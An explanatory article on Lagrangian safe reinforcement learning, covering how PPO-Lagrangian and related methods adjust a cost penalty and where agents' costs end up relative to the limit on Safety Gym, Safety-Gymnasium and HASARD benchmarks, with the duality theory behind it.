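# Lagrangian safe reinforcement learning agents at the cost limit: settling, oscillation and overshoot

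## Training an agent under a cost limit

Safe reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns a task by trial and error and must keep its unsafe behavior within a limit set by a person. The agent is a program that acts in a real or simulated environment. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and training makes actions that led to high reward more likely. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which counts unsafe events.

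The most common methods penalize the agent for each unit of cost, and raise or lower the penalty during training until the average cost fits the limit. The penalty per unit of cost is called a Lagrange multiplier, so these are known as Lagrangian methods. Their agents often end training near the limit, after cost has swung above and below it.

### A robot among hazards

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, introduced Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robot tasks that much of this work relies on. OpenAI released it in November 2019. Ji, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt and extended it in *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), after the software that linked it to its physics simulator lost support. They kept the original robots and tasks and added others, including velocity tasks, in which a simulated body earns more reward by moving faster but must stay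 within a speed limit.

The example here is Point, the simplest robot. It moves on a flat floor and has two controls, one for turning and one for driving forward or backward. Its task is to reach the goal, a circle on the floor that moves to a new random place each time the robot enters it. An episode lasts 1,000 time steps. At the first constrained difficulty level, the floor also has eight hazards, circular zones that the robot should stay out of. The robot can drive through a hazard without slowing down, and the direct way to the goal often leads through one.

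At each step, the robot receives a reward proportional to how much closer it has moved to the goal, according to Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal*. The reward is negative if the robot moves away, and reaching the goal adds a bonus. The cost is 1 for each step inside a hazard and 0 for any other step. The reward doesn't depend on the hazards, so an agent that learns from reward alone has no reason to avoid them.

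The robot gets 16 distance readings from around its body for the goal, 16 for the hazards and 16 for a vase on the floor (hitting the vase adds no cost at this level), along with readings from its own motion sensors, but no map. The policy, the rule by which the agent picks its actions, is a neural network that turns these readings into probabilities for the possible control settings. Because the simulator changes the layout for every episode, a policy cannot succeed by memorizing one route.

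Return and cost measure how well a policy does. Return is the total reward the policy collects in an episode, and cost is the number of unsafe steps it takes in an episode, both averaged over episodes.

The full suite varies three things:

- **Robot:** Point; Car, which steers by driving its two wheels at different speeds; and Doggo, a four-legged robot with twelve controls, which must learn to walk before it can do anything else.
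- **Task:** Goal, as above; Button, in which the robot presses whichever button is currently lit; and Push, in which it moves a box to a goal.
- **Level:** 1, with some unsafe elements, and 2, with many more. There is also a level 0 with none, for checking that an agent can learn the task at all.

That makes 18 environments with a constraint. Besides hazards, the unsafe elements include fragile vases, fixed pillars, moving objects called gremlins and buttons that the robot should not press. In their experiments, Ray and colleagues merged these into one signal, which is 1 if anything unsafe happens in a step and 0 otherwise. A robot that knocks a vase while standing in a hazard therefore adds only 1 to the episode's total cost, which cannot exceed 1,000.

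Safety Gym does not set a cost limit because its designers thought users should choose their own. In their experiments, they used a limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode, or 2.5% of the steps.

### A limit on an average

The formal name for this kind of problem is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of the states an environment can be in, the actions open to the agent, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, and the rewards. A CMDP adds one or more cost functions, each with its own limit. With a single cost, the problem is to find the policy π that solves

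maximize J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where J_r is the policy's expected return, J_c its expected cost per episode and d the cost limit. A policy that meets the condition is feasible, and the solution is the feasible policy with the highest return. Many papers define J_r and J_c with a discount factor, which gives later steps less weight. Ray and colleagues used plain totals over the episode, so that in their experiments d = 25 really means 25 steps.

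The limit applies to an average over episodes, so it doesn't cap any single episode or forbid any particular unsafe step. A Point robot can satisfy it by spending exactly 25 steps in hazards in every episode, or by spending none in nine episodes and 250 in the tenth.

Stricter formulations limit the probability that an episode's cost exceeds some value, the average cost of the worst few percent of episodes, or the expected cost in each state. The standard Safety Gym experiments use none of these.

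### Why not a fixed penalty?

An easier way to discourage unsafe behavior is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for every unsafe step and then train the agent as usual. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* announcement (2019) uses a self-driving car to illustrate the problem with this method. The car earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and the pay per trip is high enough, reckless driving can be the most profitable policy. With a constraint, the designer instead chooses an acceptable collision rate, and training raises the fine until the car meets it.

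Ray and colleagues give two reasons for preferring limits to penalties. The first is that a designer can't tell how safe a given penalty will make an agent without training one. The agent learns unsafe behavior if the penalty is too small, and it may learn nothing if the penalty is too large, because staying put is safer than trying the task.

In theory, a correct fixed penalty exists. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues note in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that training with the optimal multiplier is equivalent to solving the constrained problem. But they quote an earlier paper's warning that finding this multiplier "can be as hard as solving the RL problem itself".

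The second reason is that a fixed penalty may eventually produce a safe policy but still allow a great deal of damage during training, which is serious if the robot is learning in a real factory. This argument depends on the algorithm as much as on the formalism. The CMDP defines which policies are acceptable but, as Ray and colleagues acknowledge, does not by itself describe how to keep the agent within the limit while it explores.

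They argue that there is usually a point beyond which reducing cost further no longer makes a system meaningfully safer, and that the limit marks this point. This argument fits wear on a robot's joints better than it fits injuries to people.

A more basic objection is that someone still has to write the cost function, and if it leaves out a kind of harm, the agent can cause that harm without breaking the limit. Ray and colleagues reply that an agent can learn a cost function from human judgments, as it can a reward function, and that prohibitions should carry over between tasks more easily than goals do. For example, a rule against hitting people is relevant whatever the robot is building. They offer this as a conjecture, which their experiments do not test because every cost function in Safety Gym is written by hand.

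### From the limit to a price

Lagrangian methods fold the limit into the quantity that training maximizes. The combined objective, called the Lagrangian, is

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

where λ is the multiplier. The bracket is positive when the policy's cost is above the limit and negative when it is below. Training looks for the policy that makes L as large as possible when λ takes whatever value makes L smallest.

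This rule recovers the original problem because it selects the feasible policy with the highest return. If a policy's cost is above the limit, raising λ lowers L without bound, so the policy is never selected. If the cost is below the limit, L is smallest at λ = 0, where it equals the return. If the cost is exactly at the limit, the bracket is zero and L equals the return for every λ.

When λ is fixed, the problem becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The term λd does not depend on the policy, so the agent only has to maximize J_r − λJ_c, the return minus λ for each unsafe step. If λ is 0.5, each step in a hazard subtracts half a unit of reward. Almost any reinforcement learning algorithm can handle this objective with small changes, which is much of the method's practical appeal.

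In practice nobody solves the problem completely for one value of λ before trying the next. Training alternates between improving the policy a little at the current price and adjusting the price a little from the measured cost, an arrangement that optimization theorists call primal-dual. The price moves by the rule

new λ = max(0, λ + K(J_c − d))

where K is a step size, also called the multiplier's learning rate. If cost is above the limit, λ rises in proportion to the excess. If cost is below, λ falls. The floor at zero is there because a negative λ would pay the robot for entering hazards.

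### One round of PPO-Lagrangian

The usual baseline, PPO-Lagrangian, combines this rule with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a popular algorithm that improves a policy through small updates. In each round of training, the robot first gathers experience with the policy held fixed. For Point and Car, Ray and colleagues collected 30,000 steps per round, which is 30 full episodes, and trained for 10 million steps, or about 330 rounds. For Doggo, they used 60,000 steps per round and trained for 100 million steps.

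The algorithm then estimates J_c, which cannot be observed directly, by averaging the total costs of the episodes it has just collected. The estimate is noisy because it uses only 30 episodes.

Next comes the multiplier. SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, a page of documentation for the algorithm library that Ji and colleagues released with Safety-Gymnasium, has an example with a measured cost of 50, a limit of 25, a starting λ of 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.035. The plain rule gives

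0.001 + 0.035 × (50 − 25) = 0.876

One bad batch has raised the penalty for an unsafe step from almost nothing to nearly a full unit of reward. If the next batch had a cost of 20, λ would drop by 0.175, to 0.701. Each update adds to the previous value, so λ is a running total of past gaps between cost and limit, except that it cannot fall below zero. Control engineers call this integral control.

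SafePO's own code raises λ more slowly because it passes the update through Adam, an optimizer that rescales each step by the size of recent gradients. Adam's first step is about as large as the learning rate, however big the gap is, so λ would go from 0.001 to roughly 0.036. Two implementations of PPO-Lagrangian with the same learning rate can therefore raise λ at very different speeds.

The last part of the round is the policy update. For every action in the batch the algorithm estimates two advantages. The reward advantage is how much more reward the action led to than the policy's average from that state, and the cost advantage is the same comparison for cost. Each estimate relies on its own neural network, called a critic. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, kept the two critics separate because λ may change quickly,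 and a single critic trained on the combined signal would have to chase it. The algorithm then merges the two numbers:

combined advantage = (reward advantage − λ × cost advantage) / (1 + λ)

PPO makes actions with a positive combined advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Its objective does not improve further if an action's probability changes by more than a set proportion in one round (20% in SafePO's settings).

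Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the size of the policy's updates steady. Stooke and colleagues explain that without it, a large λ could change the network so much at once that learning becomes unstable. The division also turns the formula into a weighted average, in which reward and cost count equally at λ = 1 and cost has 90% of the weight at λ = 9.

Suppose that cutting through a hazard has a reward advantage of 0.5 and a cost advantage of 1. The combined advantage is about 0.5 at λ = 0.001, so the policy learns to take the shortcut more often. Raising λ to 0.876 lowers the combined advantage to about −0.2, and the policy learns to go around the hazard instead. Adam's smaller first step raises λ only to 0.036, where the combined advantage is still about 0.45, so the robot would keep learning to cut through for some more rounds.

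The designer doesn't have to guess the right penalty, but still has to choose the starting value of λ and its learning rate by hand. According to *Lagrangian Methods*, the tutorial for OmniSafe, another widely used code library, high values of either can leave the agent with little reward, while low values can let it break the limit.

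## Where measured costs end up relative to the limit

PPO-Lagrangian's final cost relative to the limit varies between and within benchmarks. On HASARD, a 2025 benchmark built on the video game Doom, its average cost ended within 15% of the limit in 15 of 18 settings. On Safety-Gymnasium, it ended anywhere from zero to two and a half times the limit. On Safety Gym, the oldest of the three benchmarks, the method roughly obeys the limit, but the summary scores don't show how far below the limit a policy ends.

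### Safety Gym's scores

In 2019 Ray and colleagues trained five algorithms on all 18 constrained environments, with a limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode and three random seeds per environment. PPO and the older Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) did not use the cost. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian added a learned multiplier to them. The fifth algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), is a version of TRPO that calculates a new penalty at every update instead of carrying a multiplier over from the previous one. It is meant to keep the policy within the limit throughout training, not just at the end.

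The environments differ greatly in how much reward and danger they offer. To make the results comparable, Ray and colleagues divided each of three measures by plain PPO's value in the same environment, then averaged over environments.

Normalized return is the policy's return at the end of training divided by PPO's. Normalized violation compares how far the two policies end above the limit:

violation = max(0, J_c − 25) / (PPO's J_c − 25)

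Suppose the limit is 25 unsafe steps per episode and PPO ends at 125, which is 100 above it. A policy that ends at 35 is 10 above the limit and scores 0.1. Policies that end at 25 or 3 both score 0.

The last measure, the cost rate, is the number of unsafe steps since training began divided by the total number of steps. With episodes of 1,000 steps and a limit of 25, a run that meets the limit on average has a cost rate of at most 0.025. The normalized version divides this rate by PPO's, so a score of 0.5 means half as many unsafe steps as PPO took during training.

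PPO scores 1 on every measure by definition. These are the other algorithms' averages over the 18 environments:

| Measure | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO | TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 0.24 | 0.331 | 0.784 | 1.094 |
| Violation | 0.026 | 0.018 | 0.593 | 1.132 |
| Cost rate | 0.245 | 0.265 | 0.646 | 1.004 |

PPO-Lagrangian removed more than 97% of PPO's excess cost, but its return was about three quarters lower than PPO's. It took about a quarter as many unsafe steps as PPO during training. Ray and colleagues also plotted each algorithm's average cost during training, with the limit marked. They concluded that the Lagrangian methods "more-or-less reliably enforce constraints", while CPO failed to fully satisfy them in nearly every environment.

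This is good evidence that the multiplier brings cost down to near the limit. It's weaker evidence that cost settles there, because the violation score is zero for any cost at or below 25. The score also slightly overstates violation when cost swings evenly around the limit, because the swings above count and the swings below don't cancel them.

The cost rate has the opposite weakness, since a run whose cost alternates between 0 and 50 has the same rate as a run that stays at 25. Ray and colleagues acknowledge this and call the oscillating run clearly less desirable. They still prefer the cost rate to a count of violations because it corresponds directly to how many unsafe things happened and allows comparisons between runs of different lengths.

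The averages also include runs that failed at the task despite low violation scores. On the six environments with Doggo, the four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian learned essentially nothing, with a normalized return of 0.0 and a violation of 0.021. TRPO-Lagrangian's return was 0.054. PPO without a constraint learned to walk and do the tasks, so the algorithm was capable of controlling the robot.

More hazards had a similar effect. From level 1 to level 2, PPO-Lagrangian's return fell from 0.354 to 0.126, and its normalized violation fell from 0.034 to 0.019.

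CPO's results in Safety Gym surprised its testers and contradicted those in the 2017 paper that introduced it. Achiam was an author of that paper and also helped design Safety Gym. On the Point environments, CPO matched PPO's return (1.005) but still had about a third of PPO's excess cost (0.353). On Doggo, its violation was 1.065, worse than that of PPO, which ignored the cost. Plain TRPO, the algorithm CPO was built on, scored 1.513 there, so CPO reduced the excess, but not nearly enough to meet the limit.

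Ray and colleagues blame approximation errors, since CPO doesn't solve the constrained problem exactly at each update. They infer that Safety Gym is harder than the environments used in earlier tests of CPO. They also left out a learned predictor of failures that was part of the original CPO, and caution that they tuned all the algorithms by hand and may not have found the best settings for any of them. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that CPO is worse in general, but it does show that an algorithm designed to satisfy a limit at every update can still have a measured cost above it.

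### Scatter in Safety-Gymnasium

Ji and colleagues divided each policy's final cost by the limit of 25, so 1.00 means exactly at the limit. They also divided each policy's return by PPO's, as Safety Gym did.

Their main comparison covers 20 navigation tasks at level 1, one for each pairing of five robots with four task types. It adds two robots, Racecar and Ant (another robot with legs), and one task type, Circle, which rewards the robot for moving along a circle and adds a cost when it crosses walls that cut off part of the circle. The table gives PPO-Lagrangian's cost as a multiple of the limit, followed in brackets by its return as a share of PPO's.

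| Robot | Goal | Button | Push | Circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 1.50 (0.47) | 1.32 (0.22) | 1.33 (0.98) | 0.93 (0.86) |
| Car | 0.39 (0.43) | 0.47 (0.01) | 0.78 (0.46) | 0.82 (0.81) |
| Racecar | 0.51 (0.26) | 1.94 (−0.01) | 0.00 (−0.40) | 1.90 (0.83) |
| Doggo | 0.00 (0.05) | 0.03 (0.01) | 0.00 (0.09) | 0.46 (0.77) |
| Ant | 0.94 (0.26) | 0.86 (0.09) | 0.00 (0.13) | 2.56 (0.79) |

Six of the 20 costs are above the limit, and eight are below half of it. Only two are within 10% of the limit. The mean is 0.84 times the limit, but this comes mostly from averaging large excesses with zeros rather than from costs settling a little under the limit.

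PPO exceeded the limit on all of these tasks, with costs ranging from 1.31 to 33 times the limit. So the scatter isn't due to limits that the agents would have met without a constraint.

Results on the level 2 versions of the same tasks were similar, but with more violations. PPO-Lagrangian ended above 25 on nine of them and below 12.5 on five. Over all 40 tasks, it was above the limit on 15, below half of it on 13, and within 10% of it on four. Its highest cost was 63.9, for Ant on Circle at level 1, and its cost for Point on Goal at level 2 was 59.4.

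The costs of other algorithms did not cluster tightly around the limit either. CPO's cost ended above the limit on 12 of the 20 level 1 tasks, twice as many as PPO-Lagrangian's. It reached 4.01 times the limit for Ant on Button and 3.13 times for Car on Circle.

Ji and colleagues also found that PPO-Lagrangian oscillates more than CPO, which may seem to conflict with that result. For this comparison, they sorted costs during training into bands by their position relative to the limit. PPO-Lagrangian spent a larger share of its training in the two extreme bands, "Strongly Unsafe" and "Strongly Safe", while CPO's costs were more concentrated in the middle.

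Both findings can be true because the bands show how widely cost ranged over a whole run, while the table shows the cost at the end. CPO could avoid the extremes and still finish above the limit on most tasks, and PPO-Lagrangian could finish below the limit on most tasks after spending much of its training far above or far below it. If PPO-Lagrangian's cost is still oscillating when training stops, its final cost also depends on the point in the oscillation at which training stops.

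The same distinction between behavior during training and final cost applies to CPPO-PID, a variant that adds proportional and derivative feedback to the multiplier's integral control. Ji and colleagues found that, over the whole of training, it entered the Strongly Unsafe band less often than PPO-Lagrangian and had a larger share of Safe states. Yet its final costs were above the limit on 11 of the 20 tasks, including 2.87 times the limit for Racecar on Push and 2.47 times for Car on Goal.

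### Closer to the limit in Doom

HASARD gives the clearest case of settling. The agent sees the game from a first-person view and must learn from images. There are six tasks, each at three levels of difficulty:

- Armament Burden: deliver weapons without carrying too much weight.
- Volcanic Venture: collect items without walking on lava.
- Precipice Plunge: descend a cave without being hurt in a fall.
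- Remedy Rush: collect health items and leave the decoys.
- Collateral Damage: shoot enemies without hitting neutral characters.
- Detonator's Dilemma: blow up barrels without harming neutral characters.

Cost in HASARD depends on how severe unsafe events are as well as how often they occur, so a fall from a greater height adds more cost. The default cost limit is 50 for the first three tasks and 5 for the others. The benchmark's designers chose these values by experiment, to make the tasks hard while leaving some room for error.

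Each algorithm trained for 500 million steps with five random seeds, fifty times as many steps as Safety Gym's Point and Car agents. Each published cost is an average over the last ten measurements from each of the five runs. The table gives the results for PPO-Lagrangian and for PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier.

| Task and limit | PPO-Lagrangian, levels 1 / 2 / 3 | PID version, levels 1 / 2 / 3 |
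|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden, 50 | 52.4 / 53.5 / 31.9 | 49.8 / 50.3 / 33.9 |
| Volcanic Venture, 50 | 52.0 / 53.1 / 52.5 | 50.5 / 50.4 / 49.0 |
| Precipice Plunge, 50 | 45.0 / 52.4 / 35.0 | 43.9 / 50.8 / 49.6 |
| Remedy Rush, 5 | 5.25 / 5.72 / 9.74 | 4.90 / 5.15 / 5.14 |
| Collateral Damage, 5 | 5.61 / 5.61 / 5.29 | 5.03 / 5.12 / 4.97 |
| Detonator's Dilemma, 5 | 5.62 / 5.34 / 5.26 | 5.25 / 4.92 / 4.87 |

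PPO-Lagrangian ended above the limit in 15 of the 18 settings. In 14 of them the excess was between 4% and 14%. In the other, Remedy Rush at level 3, the cost was almost double the limit. HASARD describes the method as adhering closely to the limits, but adds that continually adjusting the multiplier makes the cost fluctuate and prevents the method from meeting them consistently.

The PID version's cost ended within 5% of the limit in 16 of 18 settings. It was slightly above the limit in nine settings and below it in the other nine. The designers say the method "consistently meets the constraints", which is true only if a small excess is acceptable.

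The PID version had a higher return than standard PPO-Lagrangian in all 18 settings and a lower cost in 16 of them. On Collateral Damage at level 1, for example, it had a return of 43.3 at a cost of 5.03, compared with PPO-Lagrangian's return of 29.1 at a cost of 5.61.

HASARD also tests directly whether the limit determines where cost ends up. It retrained PPO-Lagrangian on the level 1 tasks with the limits halved and with the limits raised by half, so that a limit of 50 became 25 or 75. Cost followed the limit in each case, which it would not have done if the tasks merely happened to have a natural cost near 50 or 5. Stricter limits brought lower returns, but the size of the effect varied, and in some tasks it was out of proportion to the change in the limit.

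But an agent whose cost is near the limit may still not have found the best policy the limit allows. The designers also trained PPO with a fixed penalty that doesn't depend on the limit. On Precipice Plunge at level 1, this agent had a return of 237.7 at a cost of 0.69, compared with 231.5 at 43.9 for the PID version and 147.2 at 45.0 for PPO-Lagrangian. On Armament Burden at level 2, the fixed penalty gave a return of 7.59 at a cost of 6.2, compared with 5.50 at 50.3 for the PID version.

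The Armament Burden result arises because carrying too much slows the agent, which hurts return as well as safety. Plain PPO, which ignores the cost, had a cost of 99.6 on that level and a return of only 4.24. In these two settings, the Lagrangian agents incurred cost that a better policy would have avoided without lowering return.

The fixed penalty was unreliable. It exceeded the limit in seven of the 18 settings, including all three levels of Detonator's Dilemma. On Remedy Rush at levels 2 and 3, its cost was almost zero because the agent had learned almost nothing, with a return of 0.01. Ray and colleagues had described this problem with fixed penalties. On the level 1 tasks, an expert human player outperforms every algorithm that the designers tested.

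### When cost settles, and when it doesn't

The cost limit constrains an agent only once it has learned the task. PPO-Lagrangian ended below half the limit on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, and on six of these its return was 0.13 or less. A robot that makes little progress has few chances to enter a hazard, so its low cost reflects failure at the task.

Ji and colleagues gave TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian the same starting multiplier and multiplier learning rate, so the two differ mainly in the algorithm that improves the policy. On Push, TRPO-Lagrangian learned more of the task with both Doggo and Racecar, but it also incurred more cost. For Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 0.09 and no cost, while TRPO-Lagrangian had a return of 0.53 and a cost of 0.78 times the limit. For Racecar, return was −0.40 with PPO-Lagrangian and 0.74 with TRPO-Lagrangian, and cost rose from zero to 1.79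 times the limit.

HASARD reports a similar result from a single algorithm. After 300 million steps of training on level 3 of Remedy Rush, the PID version reached a return of 6.65 at a cost of 3.89. With the same number of steps divided equally among the three levels, starting with the easiest, it reached a return of 18.82 on level 3 at a cost of 4.90, just under the limit of 5. The agent trained only on level 3 struggled to find the goggles that let it see in the dark, so it moved only during brief periods of light. The other agent had already learned on an easier level to look for them.

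Low cost can also be temporary. On level 1 of Remedy Rush, the PID version first learned a risky strategy with high return and high cost. It then stopped moving to avoid the penalty, and only later learned to collect items within the limit. If training had ended while the agent was still, the benchmark would have recorded almost no cost and almost no return.

An agent that fails to learn a task can still exceed the cost limit. For Racecar on Button, PPO-Lagrangian's return was about zero and its cost was nearly twice the limit. The Button tasks include moving gremlins, so a robot can probably accumulate cost without making any progress.

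Success at the task does not guarantee that cost will settle at the limit either. PPO-Lagrangian earned at least 77% of PPO's return with every robot on Circle, but its costs ranged from 0.46 to 2.56 times the limit. Ji and colleagues found that oscillation was most pronounced in the navigation tasks, and they link this to the randomness of those tasks. Each multiplier update also used only 20,000 steps, or 20 episodes of the usual length.

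On the velocity tasks, which are less random, PPO-Lagrangian did learn to move while keeping its cost low. Compared with PPO, it cut cost by 98% and return by 45%. On three of the six bodies, its final cost was less than a quarter of the limit: 0.22 for Ant, 0.20 for Walker2d and zero for HalfCheetah. These agents had not failed, since they kept between 44% and 54% of PPO's return.

The reason may be that cost rises sharply with speed near the speed limit. PPO's costs on these three bodies were about 900 or more per episode, so an unconstrained runner is over the speed limit nearly all the time. A runner that holds a steady speed just below the speed limit would have almost no cost, but a small increase in speed could raise it to several hundred. There may be few stable ways of running that produce a cost of about 25. The other three bodies ended closer to the cost limit, at 0.76, 0.89 and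 1.11 times the limit, so this can't be a rule for every velocity task.

A limit may also restrain an agent very little. On Precipice Plunge at level 1, the PID version earned 95% of PPO's return at a cost of 43.9, compared with 475.6 for PPO. The fixed-penalty agent showed that a descent with almost no cost could earn slightly more than the PID version did. Extra cost offered so little extra return that there was not much to push the policy's cost up to the limit of 50.

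Some of the difference between the benchmarks probably comes from how they measured cost. HASARD's figures average ten measurements from each of five runs, which smooths out swings around the limit. A published cost of 52 could come from runs that repeatedly moved between 40 and 64. Safety-Gymnasium's final costs come from ten evaluation rounds over a few seeds, so chance affects each one more.

The choice of implementation can also determine whether PPO-Lagrangian ends above or below the limit. Ji and colleagues compared their version with the one OpenAI had released for Safety Gym, on ten of the same tasks and with the same limit of 25. For Point on Goal, their version ended at 1.50 times the limit with a return of 0.47, while OpenAI's ended at 0.77 times the limit with a return of 0.66. For Point on Button, their version ended at 1.32 times the limit and OpenAI's at 0.96 times.

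## Why the best permitted policy usually lies at the limit

If training always found the best policy that the limit allows, the choice of implementation would not matter. Cost would end exactly at the limit on most benchmark tasks. This follows from a short argument about mixing two policies, which applies whenever an agent could get more reward by breaking the limit.

### Tossing a coin between two policies

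Suppose a robot has only two policies. The careful policy has a return of 10 and a cost of 0, and the fast policy has a return of 30 and a cost of 100. If the cost limit is 25, the fast policy exceeds it and the careful policy uses none of it.

The robot can do better by tossing a biased coin at the start of each episode. If it follows the fast policy in 25% of episodes and the careful policy in the rest, its averages are

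return = 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 30 = 15

cost = 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 100 = 25

The mixture meets the limit even though a quarter of the episodes have a cost of 100, because the limit applies to the average cost per episode. Using the fast policy more often would break the limit, and using it less often would lower the return.

The same step proves a general claim: if every policy that maximizes return has a cost above d, then every best permitted policy has a cost of exactly d. Take any policy π whose cost is below d, and let φ be a policy that maximizes return. By assumption, φ costs more than d. Since π meets the limit, it can't be one of the maximizers, so φ earns more than π. Now follow φ with probability

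p = (d − J_c(π)) / (J_c(φ) − J_c(π))

and π otherwise. This p lies between 0 and 1 because d lies between the two costs. The mixture's cost is exactly d, and its return is higher than π's by p × (J_r(φ) − J_r(π)). Any policy with unused allowance therefore has a permitted rival that earns more, so it can't be the best.

The proof uses a policy that tosses a coin before each episode to decide which of two policies to follow, although an agent normally picks each action from what it observes and doesn't remember an earlier toss. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) shows that the toss isn't needed when totals are discounted. An ordinary policy that randomizes its actions can match the average totals of any such mixture by choosing each action in each state as often as the mixture does.

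With a single cost limit, an optimal policy never needs to mix more than two deterministic policies. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) proves, for long-run averages, that an optimal mixture needs at most one more policy than there are binding limits. *Fast Adaptation of Activity Sensing Policies in Mobile Devices* (2016) mixes two policies, one trained with a multiplier slightly above the optimum and the other slightly below, and uses the ratio above to set the odds between them.

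### The price of the allowance

In the example, switching from the careful policy to the fast one adds 20 to return and 100 to cost, or 0.2 of return per unit of cost. This ratio is the optimal multiplier, λ*. The fast policy has the higher penalized return when the multiplier is below 0.2, and the careful policy does when it is above 0.2. At 0.2, both policies have a penalized return of 10.

A condition called complementary slackness links the price to the limit:

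λ*(J_c − d) = 0

where J_c is the cost of a best permitted policy. A product is zero only if one of its factors is zero, so either the price is zero or the cost is exactly at the limit. If the best policy leaves some allowance over, the price must be zero, because more allowance would be worth nothing.

The multiplier update also has its resting point at the limit, because a positive λ stops changing only when cost equals the limit. As *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) explains, λ falls when cost is below the limit, which lets the policy updates focus on the objective. If riskier behavior earns more reward, cost then rises again. Lagrangian training therefore pushes cost toward the limit from both above and below, and can overshoot in either direction.

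### Zero duality gap

Adjusting the multiplier λ helps only if some value of λ leads to the best permitted return. For any λ, the highest value of the Lagrangian over all policies is an upper bound on that return. The dual problem is to find the λ that gives the lowest bound. The duality gap is the difference between this lowest bound and the best permitted return.

| λ | Policy with the highest Lagrangian | Upper bound on return |
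|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Fast | 30 − 0.1 × (100 − 25) = 22.5 |
| 0.2 | Fast and careful tie | 10 − 0.2 × (0 − 25) = 15 |
| 0.3 | Careful | 10 − 0.3 × (0 − 25) = 17.5 |

The lowest bound is 15, equal to the mixture's return, so the gap is zero. If the robot could not toss a coin, its best permitted return would be 10 and the gap would be 5.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the duality gap is zero for CMDPs in general, assuming that rewards and costs are bounded and that at least one policy meets the limit with room to spare (Slater's condition). The result is not obvious, because the problem isn't convex in the policy, and non-convex problems often have a gap.

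Their proof also relies on mixing. A mixture of the best policies for two different limits meets a limit in between and has a return in between, and the best policy for that limit does at least as well. The best return is therefore a concave function of the limit, which means each extra unit of allowance adds no more return than the unit before it. A standard theorem then gives a gap of zero.

The guarantee can fail if the agent must meet the limit in each of a range of possible environments. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example where the duality gap is positive but disappears when the range shrinks to a single environment.

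The result is weaker for neural networks. If a network can match the action probabilities of any policy to within an error ε, Paternain and colleagues bound the loss by a constant times ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, a common setting, dividing by 1 − γ multiplies the error by 100. They concede that most networks in use don't meet the condition, because these networks output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. Such a network can't steer sharply left half the time and sharply right the other half without also often going straight.

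The convergence proof by Paternain and colleagues also assumes that, for every multiplier λ, the learning algorithm gets within a fixed distance of the best policy. Nothing guarantees this for a network that takes only a few gradient steps between multiplier updates. In a small test, they had an agent cross a grid by one of two bridges and required it to avoid the unsafe one with 99% probability. When they solved for the best route exactly at each multiplier, the gap effectively vanished. When they took one gradient step instead, the gap shrank more slowly, and their theory guarantees only that it ends near zero.

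Even a perfect optimizer with the right multiplier can choose a policy that exceeds the cost limit. In the example, the careful policy, the fast policy and every mixture of them score the same at λ = 0.2. An agent that picks the fast policy therefore maximizes the Lagrangian, but its cost is four times the limit.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) give an extreme example of such ties in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and as much time as possible in an area between them. The optimal multipliers are both 1, and at those values every policy scores the same, including one that never leaves the first region. The optimal multipliers therefore give the optimal value of the constrained problem, but don't always identify a policy that solves it.

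Guarantees for primal-dual training have a similar gap. They typically cover a mixture of all the policies produced during training, from which the user would draw one at random, according to *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026). People normally deploy the final policy, which may break the limit by a wide margin even when the mixture meets it.

### Exceptions

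The proof requires that every return-maximizing policy exceed the limit. If the limit in the example were 150, the robot could use the fast policy all the time and stay 50 below the limit. The limit would not bind, and its Lagrange multiplier would be zero. Ray and colleagues trained unconstrained agents on Safety Gym partly to rule out this case, by checking that doing well at a task does not automatically produce safe behavior.

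A limit also doesn't bind if the safest way to do a task earns the most reward, as when a heavy load slows an agent down. Even if safety and reward conflict in some situations, the limit binds only if the total cost of the highest-reward policy exceeds it.

Some designers rule out randomness. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* notes that random choices are hard to justify in uses such as autonomous driving, because they make it harder to explain a decision or say who is accountable for it. If the robot in the example had to use the same policy in every episode, the careful policy would be best, and its cost would be 0. The post shows that banning randomness can reduce the return by as much as the difference between the best and worst policies.

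A neural network can sometimes reach the cost limit without flipping a coin between policies, because it can raise its cost gradually by passing a little closer to the hazards or cutting through them slightly more often. But return may fall before it rises, and gradient training may then stop at a policy whose cost is still below the limit. Training can also stop before the agent has learned the task at all, as it did for several of the legged robots in Safety-Gymnasium.

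### Return against cost on eight tasks

Spoor and colleagues measured how much return each level of cost allows. They used eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks: Circle, Goal, Button and Push with the Point robot, and velocity tasks with the simulated bodies Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant. On each task they trained PPO with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, with ten random seeds per multiplier and 35 million steps per run. They averaged return and cost over the last 5% of training and drew a smoothed curve through the results.

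The curve estimates the task's Pareto frontier, the set of policies that no other policy beats on both return and cost. When a limit d binds, the best permitted policy is the one on the true frontier whose cost equals d.

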